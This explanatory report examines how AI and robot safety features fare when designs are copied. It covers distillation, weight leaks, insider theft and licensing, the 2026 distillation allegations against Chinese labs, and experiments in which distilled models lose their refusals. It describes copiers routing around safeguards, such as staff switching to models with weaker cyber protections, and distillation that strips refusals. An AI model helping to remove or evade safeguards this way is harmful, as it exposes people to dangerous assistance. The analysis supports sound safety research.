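# Whether Safety Features Survive When AI and Robot Designs Are Copied

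## What counts as a copy, and where safety features are located

Companies build safety features into AI models and robots. For example, a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb, and a factory arm stops when someone presses a red button. Other people copy these systems by training a new model on the old one's answers, downloading or stealing its files, taking a machine apart and rebuilding it, or paying for a licence. Whether a safety feature survives depends on which parts of the system the copier takes and which part contains the feature.

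The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model, GPT-5, from the system, ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. A rival who trains a model on ChatGPT's answers gets something resembling the model, but doesn't get any filters OpenAI runs on its own servers or the staff who deal with abusive accounts.

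### Originals and copies

The *original* is the system that somebody designed first. A *copy* is any system that reproduces all or part of it, with or without the owner's permission.

The words "or part" make this definition wide. *The distillation panic*, an Interconnects post by one of the developers of the Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, says that those models learned from a mix of open and closed models, and that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models derive in large part from Chinese ones. Olmo is therefore a partial copy of several models, but few people would call it a forgery, and "copy" is not meant as an accusation here.

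Much copying is done with the owner's permission. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which made smaller versions of its premium image generator for release. In a *licensed transfer*, the owner of a design hands it over by agreement, usually with documents, parts and training. The training conveys *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that practitioners have but that drawings, code and manuals do not record. By contrast, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accuse Chinese firms of running copying campaigns against their services. Toner (2026) explained in Senate testimony that the three companies regard these campaigns as breaches of their terms of service. Permission matters for safety mostly because it affects what the copier receives. A licensee may get the manuals and a week with the engineers, which someone working only from a purchased machine does not.

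A *safety feature* is any part of a system, or of how people run it, that is there to prevent harm. This includes operating practices, which no copied file or dismantled machine contains.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

A chat model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units that pass signals to one another. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a *weight*. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network gets an example wrong. The finished weights determine what the model does, so anyone who has the file containing them has the model. An *open-weight model* has weights that anyone may download, run and alter.

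In pre-training, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text and other content. This gives it broad knowledge but doesn't train it to refuse requests. Developers do that in post-training, where they show the model examples of good answers, ask people to rate its responses, and reward the kind of response that people rate highly. They also reward it for refusing dangerous requests. They may also collect the tricks that make a model misbehave and train it to handle them. The result is a *learned safeguard*, which is safe behaviour trained into a model and stored in its weights.

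A model's refusal behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else the model can do. No part of the file is labeled "refusals", so nobody can confirm that a copy has the safeguard just by opening the file and looking for it. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) cites earlier research that found refusal encoded as a linear direction, or roughly one consistent pattern, in a model's internal activity. If refusal is that compact, it could plausibly fade while the model's coding and arithmetic abilities stay the same.

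*Distillation* means training one model, the *student*, on the outputs of another, the *teacher*. The copier prompts the teacher, saves its answers and uses them as training data. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers needed as few as 1,000 examples from leading models to fine-tune a highly capable model. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, distilling a large teacher into a small student involves minimal loss of performance. A company distilling its own model can also train the student on the teacher's inner workings. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outsiders often have only the outputs.

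A copier's student model has usually been trained already, often as a chat model that refuses some requests. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks can weaken those refusals. The copier's model can therefore end up with fewer protections than it had before the copying.

### The four locations

Learned safeguards are only one kind. A *surrounding safeguard* is software outside the model or controller that checks or limits it, such as a filter, a monitor, or a prompt for the user's permission before an AI agent deletes a file. A *physical safeguard* is a safety feature in the hardware, such as an emergency stop, a fuse or a force limit. An *operating safeguard* is protection that the people who run a system provide through account checks, updates, training and incident response.

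The AI examples in this table follow Bengio and colleagues' catalogue of technical safeguards. Most of the robot examples follow the 2025 edition of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, the international standard for industrial robots.

| Location | AI example | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | A chat model refuses to give instructions for a bomb | A robot-control model refuses an order to swing a tool at somebody |
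| Surrounding | A filter blocks harmful requests and answers | A software limit keeps the arm inside a permitted zone |
| Physical | A mechanism in the hardware verifies that only authorised programs are running | An emergency stop cuts the motion |
| Operating | Staff close the accounts of users who misuse the service | The firm installing the robot assesses the risks of the site |

The learned safeguard for a robot is hypothetical. The headings of the ISO standard cover stops, speed limits, interlocks and handbooks but not trained behaviour, because the standard was developed for machines that follow programmed motions. The distinction between robots and AI models is becoming less clear, however. Bengio and colleagues already count robot-control models such as Gemini Robotics and OpenVLA as general-purpose AI, and a robot running on such a model could have safety features in all four places.

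The same protective function can also be located in different parts of different machines. The ISO standard has separate requirements for limiting a robot's motion by mechanical, electro-mechanical and software means. Two arms may stop at the same point, one because it hits a steel block and the other because its software stops it. Someone who copies only the mechanical parts will reproduce the limit on the first arm but not the second.

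How much a missing safety feature matters depends on what other protections are in place. Collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, often rely on limits to their power and force. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, notes that robots working in this mode usually have no safety fence, so contact with a person can occur. Someone who copies the open layout but not the force limit removes the protection that made the layout acceptable. The omission would matter much less if the same robot were behind a fence.

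AI developers also layer their protections, a strategy that *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls defence-in-depth and illustrates with slices of Swiss cheese, in which each slice covers holes in the others. The original developer may have accepted known gaps in a safeguard trained into the model's weights because a separate filter would catch the failures. A perfect copy of the weights without the filter has the same gaps but lacks the filter's protection, so it is less safe than the original.

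Operating safeguards are the hardest to copy because they aren't part of the product. The ISO standard treats an industrial robot as an "incomplete machine" and covers its integration into a workplace in a second part. According to The Robot Report, that part emphasises risk assessment and covers the safeguarding of the finished installation. Even an exact copy of the arm therefore doesn't include those safeguards. For AI models, the equivalent is maintenance. A company that hosts a closed model can roll out a fix to every user, but Bengio and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt an update. A downloaded copy may therefore keep a flaw long after the developer has fixed it.

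### Kept, weakened, dropped or replaced

Each safety feature of the original can fare differently in the copy.

A *kept* feature works as well in the copy as it did in the original. Learned safeguards start out kept when someone copies the weights unaltered, because the file is identical. Distillation can also keep them if developers make safety the aim. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused nearly everything, including harmless requests, to train a student that learned the safety behaviour without the excessive refusals.

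A *weakened* feature still operates, but less reliably or in fewer situations. A model might refuse a blunt harmful request but answer it when it is reworded. A robot's brake might need twice the distance to stop it. Testers measure weakening in models with the *unsafe-answer rate*, the percentage of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. Suppose the original model gives harmful answers to 2 of 100 such requests, a rate of 2%, and the copy gives them to 30, a rate of 30%. *Retention* is how much of the original's safety performance the copy keeps on the same tests. It is poor in this example, even though the copy still refuses most of the requests.

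A *dropped* feature is one that the copy lacks, sometimes because the copier wants it gone. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an adversary who distils a model's cyber skills to carry out attacks that the original would have refused to help with or that its safeguards would have blocked. These are separate losses, because the refusal is a learned safeguard and the block comes from a surrounding one.

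Safety features can also be lost by accident, and distillation makes this easy. Every useful answer from a teacher model demonstrates skill, but the model refuses only when someone asks for something it won't provide. A copier collecting answers to programming questions has no reason to ask, so the training set may contain thousands of examples of good code and no refusals. A filter outside the model leaves even less of a trace, because the copier sees at most a missing answer. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) reports that safety alignment broke down in a student trained only on the teacher's safe answers. *DART* (2026) hypothesizes that distillation may pass on explicit knowledge of a task while losing the implicit constraints that kept the teacher's outputs safe. OpenAI also warns that a student trained on many harmless coding answers may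 pick up abilities that are useful to an attacker.

The companies whose models get copied put this more strongly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes illicitly distilled models as "unlikely to retain those safeguards", and the Frontier Model Forum writes that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but learn little, if any, of their sources' safety training. Both may be right about many copies, but they speak for firms with a commercial interest in stopping unlicensed distillation, and neither document reports a safety test of a distilled model.

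A copier competing on price can also leave out safeguards to save money, without meaning any harm. Filters need extra computing power, force sensors have to be bought, and moderators have to be paid. Bengio and colleagues similarly point out that people who steal model weights would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that currently push leading developers to deploy their models safely. The reason for a loss matters in practice, because a copier who lost a safeguard by accident may be glad to have it back, unlike one who removed it on purpose.

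Finally, a copier may have *replaced* the original's feature with one of its own. A manufacturer might omit a robot's force limit and sell the arm with a fence, which could be just as safe for the people nearby. In other cases the substitute serves a different purpose. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used Claude to write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive queries. From the traffic it observed, Anthropic inferred that DeepSeek was probably training its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. If that is correct, the resulting model would have new restrictions that do nothing to stop someone seeking help with a weapon. Counting refusals wouldn't reveal this, because a copy can refuse as often as the original but refuse different requests.

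### Why the loss goes unnoticed

A copy can do everything its buyer wants as well as the original does and still lack the original's safety features, because ordinary use seldom triggers them. Suppose one in 10,000 requests would make the original refuse. A buyer who tests the copy with 500 everyday requests has about a 5% chance of sending even one that would reveal the missing refusal. Likewise, a copied robot arm that lacks the original's ability to stop for people can stack boxes just as well, and the difference shows only when someone steps in front of it.

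*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* observes that the usual evaluations check whether a student model has kept the teacher's abilities at various tasks, but not whether properties such as safety training also transferred. A developer can therefore run every standard comparison and find the copy nearly as good as the original without learning anything about how it responds to a harmful request.

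Losing safeguards can make a copy look like an improvement. A copy without a filter costs less to run, and if the original was overcautious, a copy that refuses less will annoy fewer customers. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* reports experiments in which distillation made student models better at their tasks but also more likely to comply with harmful requests, so a developer who checked only the task scores would have seen only the improvement.

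## Establish what was copied and by which route

Ordinary use seldom reveals that a safety feature is missing, but knowing how a design was copied helps an assessor decide what to check. A company that trained its model on a chatbot's answers never had the chatbot's filters, so there is no need to test whether they still work. If the company copied the weights instead, it also copied the model's trained refusals, which remain at least until the company changes the weights.

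The six main ways to copy a design are to train on the original's outputs, obtain its weights, obtain its source code or written instructions, get documents from an insider, take the hardware apart, and receive the design under a licence. Some copiers use several at once. Training on outputs has caused by far the most public argument, partly because the accusers hold nearly all the evidence.

### Training on outputs

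On this route, the copier sends questions to the original model and receives its answers as text. The copier may also get *reasoning traces*, the step-by-step working that some models write out before they answer. Developers often hide or summarise these traces. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the traces are valuable to a rival because they teach a student model a method as well as facts.

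The company that hosts the original model can find evidence in its logs that someone copied it by collecting its answers. For example, hundreds of accounts with shared payment details may have sent thousands of near-identical prompts about one narrow skill, which ordinary customers don't do. But an accuser also has to show that the people behind the accounts worked for the accused company, and that the company then trained a model on the answers. The logs may help identify the people, but they don't record the training, which happens on the copier's own computers.

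Similar outputs alone don't establish that one company trained on another's responses, as IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes. Two models may sound alike because both learned from the same web pages, many of which now contain chatbot text.

The copier's own records would be better evidence. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, and found that Chinese companies and universities were using American models to produce training data. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carried the review in November 2026, adds that distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere. The documents show that the practice is widespread in China, but not that any particular flagship model was trained on such data.

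### What the American companies allege

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. OpenAI said it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled" OpenAI's models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025). In a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*. The same month, Google described an attack on its Gemini model that involved 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

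On 23 February Anthropic published much more detail, saying that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had got access through resellers. By September, when it published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic was accusing seven companies. Much of the traffic was aimed at *agentic* skills, which a model needs to carry out long tasks with software tools.

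| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | What Anthropic says the company sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long agentic tasks |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer vision; later, reasoning traces |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewrites of politically sensitive answers; later, reasoning traces |
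| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count; allegedly ran a reseller through a shell company | Agentic coding, use of tools |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | Reasoning traces, grading, cyber skills |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Training data rebuilt from its own users' conversations and coding sessions |
| SenseTime | None | No count; allegedly bought transcripts from vendors | Exchanges between Claude and other people |

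The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, and Alibaba accounts for roughly four-fifths of them. But if Alibaba's traffic ran throughout the three months, it averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day, compared with nearly 0.9 million for DeepSeek during its two weeks. Their daily rates were therefore much closer than their totals.

Anthropic explained in February how it had identified each company. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers through data attached to their requests, and it matched similar data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This is decent circumstantial evidence that MiniMax was collecting training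 data for a product, but outsiders can't check it because they can't see Anthropic's logs.

On 30 September, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign dating back to July that tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI found related activity across more than 15,000 users and attributed a core cluster to individuals linked to Moonshot. In late October the news site The Information, citing unnamed people, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* identifies those models as V4.1-Flash 1017 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nobody has published server logs or training data that would confirm the report about Astra.

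It is also uncertain how much any of this improved the Chinese models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions but concedes that outsiders struggle to measure how much capability a given campaign adds. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Z.AI missed its November target for its next flagship model, and that one person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on better defences against distillation. If that person is right, the model probably depended to some extent on distilled answers.

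### What the traffic could have taught a copy about safety

Most of the exchanges Anthropic describes concerned coding, tools and reasoning, which seldom prompt refusals, but some of the data may have been more varied. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passed Claude's answers back as their own, and saved exchanges for training. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Customers ask for all sorts of things, so those conversations probably included some refusals, and a student model could learn from them if the copier left them in the training set. Anthropic doesn't report whether either company left them in.

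If the allegation is true, a researcher who sent harmful requests to Moonshot's online service during that period may have mistaken some of Claude's refusals for those of Kimi, Moonshot's own model. Testers can avoid this by downloading the weights, where the company offers them, and running the model themselves.

Zhipu's alleged campaign shows that a filter can affect a copied model even if the copier never receives the filter. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to collect cyber skills from Claude Fable, which has stronger cyber safeguards than Anthropic's other public models. The safeguards interfered, so Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. Blocking a dangerous answer also keeps it out of the student model's training data. This protection is only partial, since Anthropic says its own research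 found that distilled models could help with biological or cyber harms even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects.

The companies say much less about how the copies behave. In February Anthropic said the copies were "unlikely to retain" safeguards but reported no test. In September it stated without qualification that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" to a model that an unauthorised lab distils, again without giving results for Qwen, Kimi or any other accused company's model. OpenAI was more cautious in its February memo, saying that safeguards are often lost. These claims are plausible given what the traffic contained, but they are inferred from the copying route. Finding out how often a particular copy refuses still requires testing it.

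### The US government's charges

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the heads of federal agencies a memorandum accusing actors based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* highlights the memorandum's concern that copiers could remove the safeguards that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". A model could lose these safeguards but keep the ones that make it refuse to help with a bomb, or the other way round. The next day the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026).

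The government made its most detailed accusations on 8 September, in an advisory that the FBI issued with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. SecureWorld reports that the agencies accuse them of extracting billions of tokens, or word fragments, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. Moonshot alone allegedly distilled 18 American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

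An advisory from three government agencies carries more weight than a company's complaint about its competitors, but this one isn't wholly independent of the companies. SecureWorld says the advisory cites industry disclosures about the resellers' networks, and it repeats the detail about MiniMax changing targets within 24 hours, which Anthropic had published in February. The advisory's list of companies differs from Anthropic's in that it adds StepFun and leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime.

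Some of the advisory's claims about particular models also need care. According to SecureWorld's summary, it links DeepSeek's campaign to the training of R1 and V3, and lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek targeted. R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so GPT-5 can't have been used to train the first version of R1, although it could have contributed to later DeepSeek models. The advisory also says that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Anthropic's September report says that Moonshot sent its relayed requests overwhelmingly to Opus, another Claude family, and attributes the attempt on Fable it describes to Zhipu. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic left out, but anyone tracing what Kimi K3 inherited should still treat its teacher model as uncertain.

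The advisory says the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is weaker than claiming that Beijing ordered them, and SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction.

### How China and the accused companies reply

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April memorandum "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

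China's Ministry of Commerce responded at greater length on 9 September, calling the charges groundless and distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American companies. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* also quotes the ministry's complaint that some American companies impose unfair terms on users, such as overly broad geographic restrictions. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Its published arguments concern whether distillation is legitimate and don't address the accounts or exchanges that Anthropic describes.

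The ministry also countered on 27 July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* reports, and in September it said that American companies' own research reports disclosed this. The claim has some merit, since Nvidia's latest Nemotron models descend largely from Chinese ones. However, many Chinese models are open to download and reuse, whereas the American companies complain about false accounts and broken terms of service. That difference matters less for safety than in a contract dispute, because an American model distilled from a Chinese one can lose the original's refusals just as easily as a Chinese model distilled from an American one.

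A week before the ministry's July statement, a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3. Moonshot denied this in July, telling China's *National Business Daily* that the model's gains came from original changes to its architecture, the arrangement of its parts. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) still cited that denial in December. A model with a new architecture can also be trained on distilled data, so proof of the changes wouldn't rule out distillation. Moonshot could support its denial by letting an independent auditor examine its training data.

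### Obtaining the weights

Someone who obtains the weights gets the whole trained model, including every learned safeguard in it. Evidence of this route can be much stronger than a comparison of answers. Two identical files have the same checksum, a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. If the copier has altered the file, investigators can compare the weights directly. Training starts from random values, so models trained separately end up with different weights even if they use the same design, and a close match is hard to explain innocently. Both checks require access to the suspected copy, so investigators have little to compare if a thief keeps the file on a private server and sells only the answers.

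Meta's LLaMA, a family of language models, is a confirmed case of a leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the models, the largest with 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later somebody posted the files on the forum 4chan, and anyone could download them. Meta then sent takedown notices to sites sharing the files.

Meta had released LLaMA after pre-training alone, so the leaked weights had no refusal training to lose. The model's main protection was the application process, an operating safeguard, which the leak removed completely even though the files were copied perfectly.

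Anthropic and OpenAI don't allege in their 2026 disclosures that any of the Chinese companies obtained their weights. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that Kimi or Qwen started with Claude's refusals and later lost them.

### Source code, instructions and insiders

The source code of an AI product contains the software around the model. It may include working safeguards, such as an agent's permission prompts, and the written instructions that the developer gives the model at the start of each conversation. However, copied code can lack parts that the safeguards depend on. If the original product sends each request to a filter on the developer's servers, the code contains the call to the filter but not the filter itself. An instruction to refuse dangerous requests works only as well as the copier's model follows instructions.

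Investigators look for matches that the task doesn't explain. Two programmers working independently may write similar functions to stop a robot arm, but they are unlikely to make the same spelling mistake in a comment or leave in the same unused line of code.

A thief can also combine stolen software with reverse engineering. Anthropic describes an operator, whom it links to Russian espionage, who stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, which contains the code and tools engineers need to build on the product. The operator spent several days using the kit to work out the system's architecture, hardware parts and suppliers. A parts list would help someone build a similar drone, but it would leave out any failed tests that led the manufacturer to choose those parts. A copier who substitutes a cheaper part could bring back one of those failures. Anthropic doesn't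 report that anyone built a copy.

Copying by insiders differs from the other routes because insiders can take documents as well as code or weights. Design files, test reports and accident reviews may record why a safety feature exists, which a copier can't learn from the finished product. Evidence is also easier to collect than in a distillation case, because the employer controls the computers from which the documents were taken.

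Axios reports that in 2024 the Justice Department indicted Linwei Ding, who had worked at Google as a software engineer. It accused him of taking trade secrets about AI and passing them to two companies in China. He had copied thousands of pages of confidential material to a personal account. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. His theft is therefore far better established than any of the distillation claims, which IBTimes UK describes as potential breaches of service agreements that no court has ruled on.

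Ding's files mainly concerned the chips in Google's data centres and the software that connects them to train large models. A company that rebuilt the system from those files could train AI more efficiently, but it wouldn't acquire any refusal behaviour, because the files described the training system and not a finished chatbot.

### Hardware and licences

A company can buy a robot, dismantle it, measure the parts and have them made. It can copy the shape and arrangement of the visible parts, including physical safeguards such as a steel block that limits the arm's travel. It may miss invisible properties such as the grade of steel in a brake spring or the force at which a clutch should slip. The controller's software may also be encrypted. As with code, the best evidence of copying is a shared feature with no function. If both arms have an unused screw hole in the same place, the second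 manufacturer probably copied the first. Robot makers' trade-secret disputes often depend on whether a rival worked from a purchased machine or from stolen files.

A licensed transfer is the easiest route to establish, since the parties sign a contract. The contract should list the drawings, software, parts and training that the owner has to deliver. An assessor can check that list for each of the original's safety features. A feature missing from the list may be one the buyer has to supply, such as a fence around a robot.

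Permission to train on a model's outputs doesn't by itself add safeguards. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI's services agreement generally prohibits customers from using outputs to develop competing models but allows specified exceptions. A customer who trains a model under one of those exceptions receives the same kind of text as someone who breaks the rules, and gets OpenAI's filters only if the agreement provides them separately.

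### Which safety features each route can convey

The table below shows whether each of the six routes could copy a safety feature, depending on which of the four places the feature is in. "Yes" means the feature could be copied in working form, "partly" means the copier gets incomplete evidence of it or has to rebuild it, and "no" means the route doesn't convey it. The insider row is for an insider who took only documents.

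| Route | Learned | Surrounding | Physical | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on outputs | Partly | No | No | No |
| Obtaining weights | Yes | No | No | No |
| Obtaining source code or instructions | No | Yes | No | No |
| Insider taking documents | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Reverse engineering of hardware | No, unless the copier also extracts a stored model | Partly | Yes | No |
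| Licensed transfer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Even a licence only partly transfers operating safeguards. The owner can hand over procedures and train the buyer's staff, but the buyer has to keep paying people to follow the procedures. A copier who used several routes should get the best result from any of them in each column. For example, someone with both the weights and the source code could have the refusals and the permission prompts.

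Suppose a company hosts a chat model with three protections. The model refuses many dangerous requests, a separate filter blocks requests for help with cyberattacks, and staff check who is opening an account. A tester sends the service 100 requests for help with cyberattacks. The model would refuse 80, and the filter blocks 18 of the other 20. The service gives 2 harmful answers, an unsafe-answer rate of 2%.

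A rival now trains its own model on a million of the service's answers to ordinary programming questions. If one request in 10,000 led to a refusal, the collection contains 100 refusals, and the rival may well delete them because they contain no code. The filter and the account checks stay with the original company. How often the new model refuses will therefore depend mostly on the model the rival started with and how the extra training changed it, so nobody can calculate the new model's unsafe-answer rate from the original's 2%.

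A thief who obtains the weights gets a more predictable copy. It refuses the same 80 requests, because the learned safeguard is intact, but without the filter it answers the other 20. Its unsafe-answer rate is 20%, ten times that of the service, even though the thief copied the model perfectly. The thief can also give access to people the company's staff would have turned away, and the model will refuse those 80 requests only until someone retrains it.

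## Models trained on another model's outputs

Since late 2025, several groups have trained small open-weight models on other models' outputs and tested how they then respond to harmful requests. Most of the trained models became less safe than they were before, and a few became safer. The outcome seems to depend on whether the training data contain clear refusals and on how much the training disrupts the model's existing tendency to refuse.

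### The training objective

The copier starts with a list of prompts, x₁ to x_N, and the answers the teacher gave to them, y₁ to y_N. Training adjusts the student's weights to make those recorded answers as likely as possible. In practice it minimises a quantity that engineers call the loss:

Loss = −[log p(y₁ | x₁) + log p(y₂ | x₂) + … + log p(y_N | x_N)]

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the student gives answer y to prompt x. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a recorded answer has three tokens, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The whole answer has a probability of 0.1 and adds about 2.3 to the loss. If training raises each token's probability to 0.9, the answer's probability rises to about 0.73 and its contribution to the loss falls to about 0.3.

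The student's training loss covers only the prompts given to the teacher. If nobody asked the teacher how to make a nerve agent, a student that would refuse that request and a student that would answer it get the same loss, as long as they do equally well on the prompts that were given.

### Missing refusals and erosion

A distilled model can lack refusals for two reasons, and they call for different remedies.

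*Missing refusals* in the training data explain why a student doesn't acquire the teacher's safeguards. Adding refusals to the data might fix this.

*Erosion* is the loss of refusals that the student had before copying began. A model uses the same weights to answer every prompt, so training it on programming answers can also change how it responds to a request for bomb-making instructions. If every training answer begins with useful content, the student may learn to begin that way whatever the request. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, cite research suggesting that safety training often adds only a fragile "wrapper" around a model's unsafe abilities, and that later training on unrelated tasks can remove it. They also cite work in which training on harmless data written by people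 weakened a model's safety, so erosion can happen without a teacher model.

Comparing a student model with its own starting version measures how much of its safety behavior was lost in training. A comparison with the teacher is less informative, because the student may have lost safety behavior it started with or never acquired the teacher's.

### A student trained on harmless medical answers

*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, published by Sohely Jahan and Ruimin Sun in December 2025, describes an experiment that resembles cheap commercial copying. Jahan and Sun sent 48,000 questions from public medical datasets to Meditron-7B, a medical language model, and used 25,000 of its answers to train Meta's LLaMA-3 8B. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The training cost about $12.

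They then gave 50 harmful medical requests, such as how to forge a medical licence, to the teacher (Meditron), the student and an untouched copy of LLaMA-3. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, flagged 43 of the student's replies, 33 of Meditron's and 23 of the untouched LLaMA-3's.

By this measure, Meditron had very little safety to pass on. It was less safe than the model the researchers were training to imitate it, and a perfect imitation would have raised that model's count of unsafe replies from 23 to 33. The count actually rose by 20, so copying Meditron faithfully could explain only half of the increase.

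A larger test gives better evidence that the training itself made the student less safe. On 5,000 harmful requests written by another model, the student gave unsafe answers 65.3% of the time, compared with 48.9% for Meditron and 47.7% for the starting model. If the student had imitated Meditron perfectly, its rate would have risen by about one percentage point, but it rose by nearly 18.

It is less clear that the student lost many refusals, because the starting model had few to begin with. Jahan and Sun call that model "base", which usually means a model without refusal training. It gave substantive replies to 39 of the 50 requests, and the student gave them to 47. The student therefore refused 8 fewer requests but gave 20 more unsafe replies, so much of the rise probably came from replies that became more harmful. In the larger test, the student's unsafe replies contained specialised medical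 advice more often than the starting model's did.

The count of substantive replies also makes Meditron look much safer. It gave only 7, yet Llama Guard flagged 33 of its replies as unsafe, so at least 26 replies count as refusals on one measure and unsafe on the other. One published example, Meditron's statement that faking a heart attack is possible but unethical, could plausibly be classified as either. The student did worse than Meditron on both measures, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which measure is used.

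More training data made the student less safe. A student trained on 5,000 answers responded unsafely to 76% of the 50 requests, and one trained on 10,000 responded unsafely to 86%.

Jahan and Sun conclude that skills transfer but safety doesn't, but their evidence about skills is thin. The trained student resembled Meditron less than the original LLaMA-3 did on BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning (0.42 against 0.50), and slightly more on another similarity measure. Neither score measures whether the medical answers are correct.

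### Erosion in models that already refuse

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Anjila Budathoki and colleagues avoided the problem of an unsafe starting point by choosing student models that already had refusal training. They paired each student with a larger teacher from the same family and trained the students on everyday instructions from Dolly, a public dataset.

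At each position in an answer, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Half of the students' training objective rewarded matching the teacher's probabilities, and the other half rewarded reproducing a reference answer. A company that copies a commercial chatbot usually can't train on these probabilities, because it sees only the tokens in the chatbot's answers.

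The researchers varied the *chat template*, the markers that show where a user's message ends and the model's reply begins. They trained some student models with these markers and others on plain text. They ran the safety tests on all of them with the markers, as in normal use. For each student, the table shows the test on which training with the markers did the most harm.

| Student | Test | Unsafe-answer rate before | After training in plain text | After training in chat format |
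|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

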